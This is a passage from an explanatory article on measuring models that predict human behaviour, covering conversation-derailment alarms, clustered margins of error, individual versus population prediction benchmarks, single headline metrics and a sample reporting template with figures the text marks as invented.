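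Tran and colleagues prove that recovery equals the accuracy of the model's last forecast minus the accuracy of its alarms. When Gemma2 saw only the latest comment instead of the whole conversation, the accuracy of its alarms fell by about 2 points, from 71.0% to 68.7%. Recovery fell from +1.8 to −4.7, so the accuracy of its last forecast must have fallen by about 9 points, from 72.8% to 64.0%. This suggests that context matters more than the accuracy of the alarms alone would show.

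The threshold for raising an alarm matters as much as the choice of model. Each model's threshold was tuned on separate conversations. Without tuning, Gemma2 had an accuracy of 67.4% and dropped from first place to joint third among the six best models.

*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compares two systems with the same accuracy, 70.9%. One is Gemma2 with its usual threshold. The other also simulates ten possible replies whenever it is about to raise an alarm, and waits for the next comment if at least eight of them would calm the conversation.

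| | Usual threshold | With simulated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| False alarms | 34.3% | 26.7% |
| Attacks foreseen | 76.1% | 68.4% |
| Average warning | 3.9 comments | 3.8 comments |

A higher threshold could also produce part of this difference, by reducing false alarms but missing more attacks. When Kim and colleagues raised the threshold until the false-alarm rate was 26.7%, Gemma2 predicted 66.8% of attacks. The simulated replies added 1.6 percentage points at the same false-alarm rate. In their second round of the same forecasting game, nine volunteers were about as accurate as the model but more cautious. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of calm conversations and predicted 55.6% of attacks.

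The two systems have equal accuracy only because half of the test conversations end in an attack. If only 5% did on a real forum, and the error rates stayed the same, the accuracy of the system with the usual threshold would fall to 66%, while that of the more cautious one would rise to 73%. Both would be less accurate than a system that never raised an alarm, which would be right 95% of the time.

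### The margin of error

Suppose a test has 100 conversations of 20 turns each, and a model gets 80% of the 2,000 turns right. If the turns were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/2,000), or 1.8 percentage points. But turns in the same conversation resemble each other. One customer may be easy to predict throughout, while another keeps changing the subject.

The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of turns per conversation and ρ is the correlation between results for two turns in the same conversation. With 20 turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The margin of error grows by the square root of the factor, from 1.8 to 3.8 points, so the 2,000 turns give the same margin as about 417 independent turns.

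Making the conversations longer would hardly reduce the margin. With 1,000 turns in each of the 100 conversations, it would still be 3.5 points. Doubling the number of conversations to 200, at the original length, would reduce it to 2.7 points.

When two models take the same test, their errors partly coincide because both tend to make mistakes on the same conversations. With separate tests, the margin for the difference between two such models would be 5.4 points. If their scores on individual conversations have a correlation of 0.8, the margin on a shared test is only 2.4 points, so a 3-point lead would be convincing. A simple way to calculate this margin is to draw whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculate the difference, and repeat a few thousand times. Drawing single turns instead would make the margin too small.

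Accuracy also varies between training runs, and more test data can't reduce that variation. Tran and colleagues average their results over five runs with different random seeds. The clusters Zhao and colleagues found are a reason to report each run as well, since an average of 50% could come from five mediocre models or from a mixture of very good and very bad ones.

### Individuals and populations

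*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) shows how far measures can disagree about the same models. It introduces Chiron, a version of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B trained on questionnaires, personal writing and the published results of social science experiments. In the individual prediction test, each model reads part of a person's record and predicts withheld answers or attributes. The test covers 4,767 cases across 29 domains, mostly questionnaires. Ye, Huo and colleagues calculate accuracy for each person first and then the standard error across people, which avoids treating one person's answers as independent.

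Chiron's average accuracy is 50.4%, compared with 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, the best of the four other models. The average gives each domain equal weight. Giving each person equal weight would raise Chiron's figure only to about 52%, because most domains have 200 people. The differences between domains are much larger:

| Domain | People | Chiron | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits and interests of bloggers | 200 | 88.7% | 64.1% |
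| Self-esteem, from personal writing | 162 | 88.3% | 48.4% |
| World Values Survey | 200 | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Mental-health condition, from tweets | 108 | 46.3% | 17.3% |
| SAPA personality items (not in training) | 200 | 34.3% | 33.8% |
| Perseverance, from tweets | 21 | 28.8% | 29.8% |
| Humour questionnaire | 54 | 28.5% | 23.1% |

Some of this spread reflects the number of possible answers, which differs between domains and changes the chance level. Chiron's lead over GPT-6 Sol also varies, from −1 to 40 percentage points. The mean lead is 8.6 points but the median is 5.4, because the bloggers, self-esteem and mental-health domains raise the mean. The lead averages 9.7 points in the 25 domains where Chiron had trained on other people's answers, and 2.1 points in the four that Ye and colleagues kept out of its prediction training. Its lead on a new questionnaire will probably be closer to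 2.1 points than to 9.7.

For the population test, each model simulated the participants in 15 experiments that Chiron had not trained on. Five measures compare the simulated results with the published ones. Effect sizes are in units of *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups.

| Model | Individual accuracy | Error in effect size | Correlation of effect sizes | Right direction | F1 for significance | Error in answer distribution |
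|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 50.4% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 90.5% | 0.68 | 0.076 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.8% | 3.90 | 0.54 | 78.6% | 0.78 | 0.164 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.2% | 1.96 | 0.70 | 83.3% | 0.74 | 0.140 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 39.3% | 1.25 | 0.68 | 81.0% | 0.74 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 81.0% | 0.78 | 0.125 |

Chiron ranks first on individual accuracy and on four of the population measures. Among the other four models, the ranking on individual accuracy is exactly reversed for errors in effect size and in answer distribution. GPT-6 Sol is the most accurate of these four on individuals but has the largest errors on both of those population measures.

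Ye and colleagues attribute this to simulated participants who answer too much alike. Suppose two groups of people differ by half a point on a rating scale, with a spread of one point within each group, so d is 0.5. A model that gets the half-point difference right but has a spread of only 0.1 gives a d of 5. A narrow spread doesn't lower the score in the individual test, where each model gives a single answer and only the match is scored.

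Four models are too few to conclude that models that predict individuals better generally simulate populations worse. The effect-size error is an average over 25 effects, so one experiment with almost identical simulated answers could account for much of GPT-6 Sol's error of 3.90. The four models' scores on direction differ by at most 2 of 42 comparisons.

Chiron comes last on significance, which measures whether the simulated experiments find statistically significant effects where the real ones did. This is mainly because F1 gives no credit for correctly finding no effect. Chiron did this in 14 of the 53 tests and the others in only 2 to 5, but they found 29 to 31 of the real effects and Chiron found 20. These counts imply that a rule that called every result significant would have an F1 of at least 0.74. If the significant and non-significant classes had equal weight, Chiron would be first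 here too.

### The case for one headline number

Someone choosing a model from a table of six measures must weigh them against each other, and it's better to do this openly than to leave it to each reader's impression. A headline number also makes it possible to rank and tune models. Kim and colleagues note that researchers often prefer accuracy for choosing an alarm threshold because it counts every kind of error. Choosing by false-alarm rate alone would favour a system that never raises an alarm.

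For a particular decision, the best single number is often the total harm a system's errors would do. On the forum where 5% of conversations end in an attack, the more cautious system would raise about 72 fewer false alarms per 1,000 conversations and miss about four more attacks. It is the better choice if a missed attack does less harm than about 19 false alarms. Moderators can discuss whether that is true more easily than they can discuss an accuracy of 70.9%.

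Fixing a target in advance also protects against choosing the most flattering measure afterwards. If two models are equally good and a researcher compares them on ten independent measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one shows a difference at the 5% level. Zheng and colleagues fix a time limit in this way. The user must reach the goal within twice the time of an error-free run, including an allowance for planned interruptions, and a program checks the result. This rule is easy to apply to new models, but a user who finishes one second late counts the same as one who never finishes.

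These arguments support choosing one number before the test and ranking models by it, but not publishing only that number, since the other figures usually take no extra work once the predictions exist.

### A reporting template

The table shows a short report filled in for a model that predicts what a customer will do next in a support chat, so that staff can prepare a reply. The model and all the figures are invented.

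| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test data | 400 chats with 400 customers, none in training; 5,640 customer turns; 8 labels |
| Headline, fixed before the test | Next act correct, averaged by chat: 68% (margin of error 2.5 points, from resampling whole chats) |
| Same predictions, averaged by turn | 61% |
| By length of chat | Up to 10 turns: 74% (240 chats); 11 to 30: 63% (100 chats); over 30: 52% (60 chats) |
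| Chats predicted entirely right | 12% |
| Baselines, averaged by chat | Shuffled predictions: 31%; commonest next act: 55% |
| Without the real history | 1 turn ahead: 68%; 3 turns: 49%; 5 turns: 41% (commonest act at 5 turns: 40%) |
| Costliest error | Foresaw 105 of 300 complaints; 45 false alarms |
| Overall mix | Complaints are 5.3% of real turns and 2.7% of predicted ones |
| Training runs | Three seeds: 67%, 68% and 69% |
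| Not tested | Other companies, other languages, chats in which staff act on the prediction |

The headline figure is 13 points above the simple rule, so the model could help staff prepare the next reply, especially in short chats. When it predicts five turns ahead, its lead is only one point. A manager who used its forecasts to set staffing for complaints would plan for half as many complaints as will arrive.
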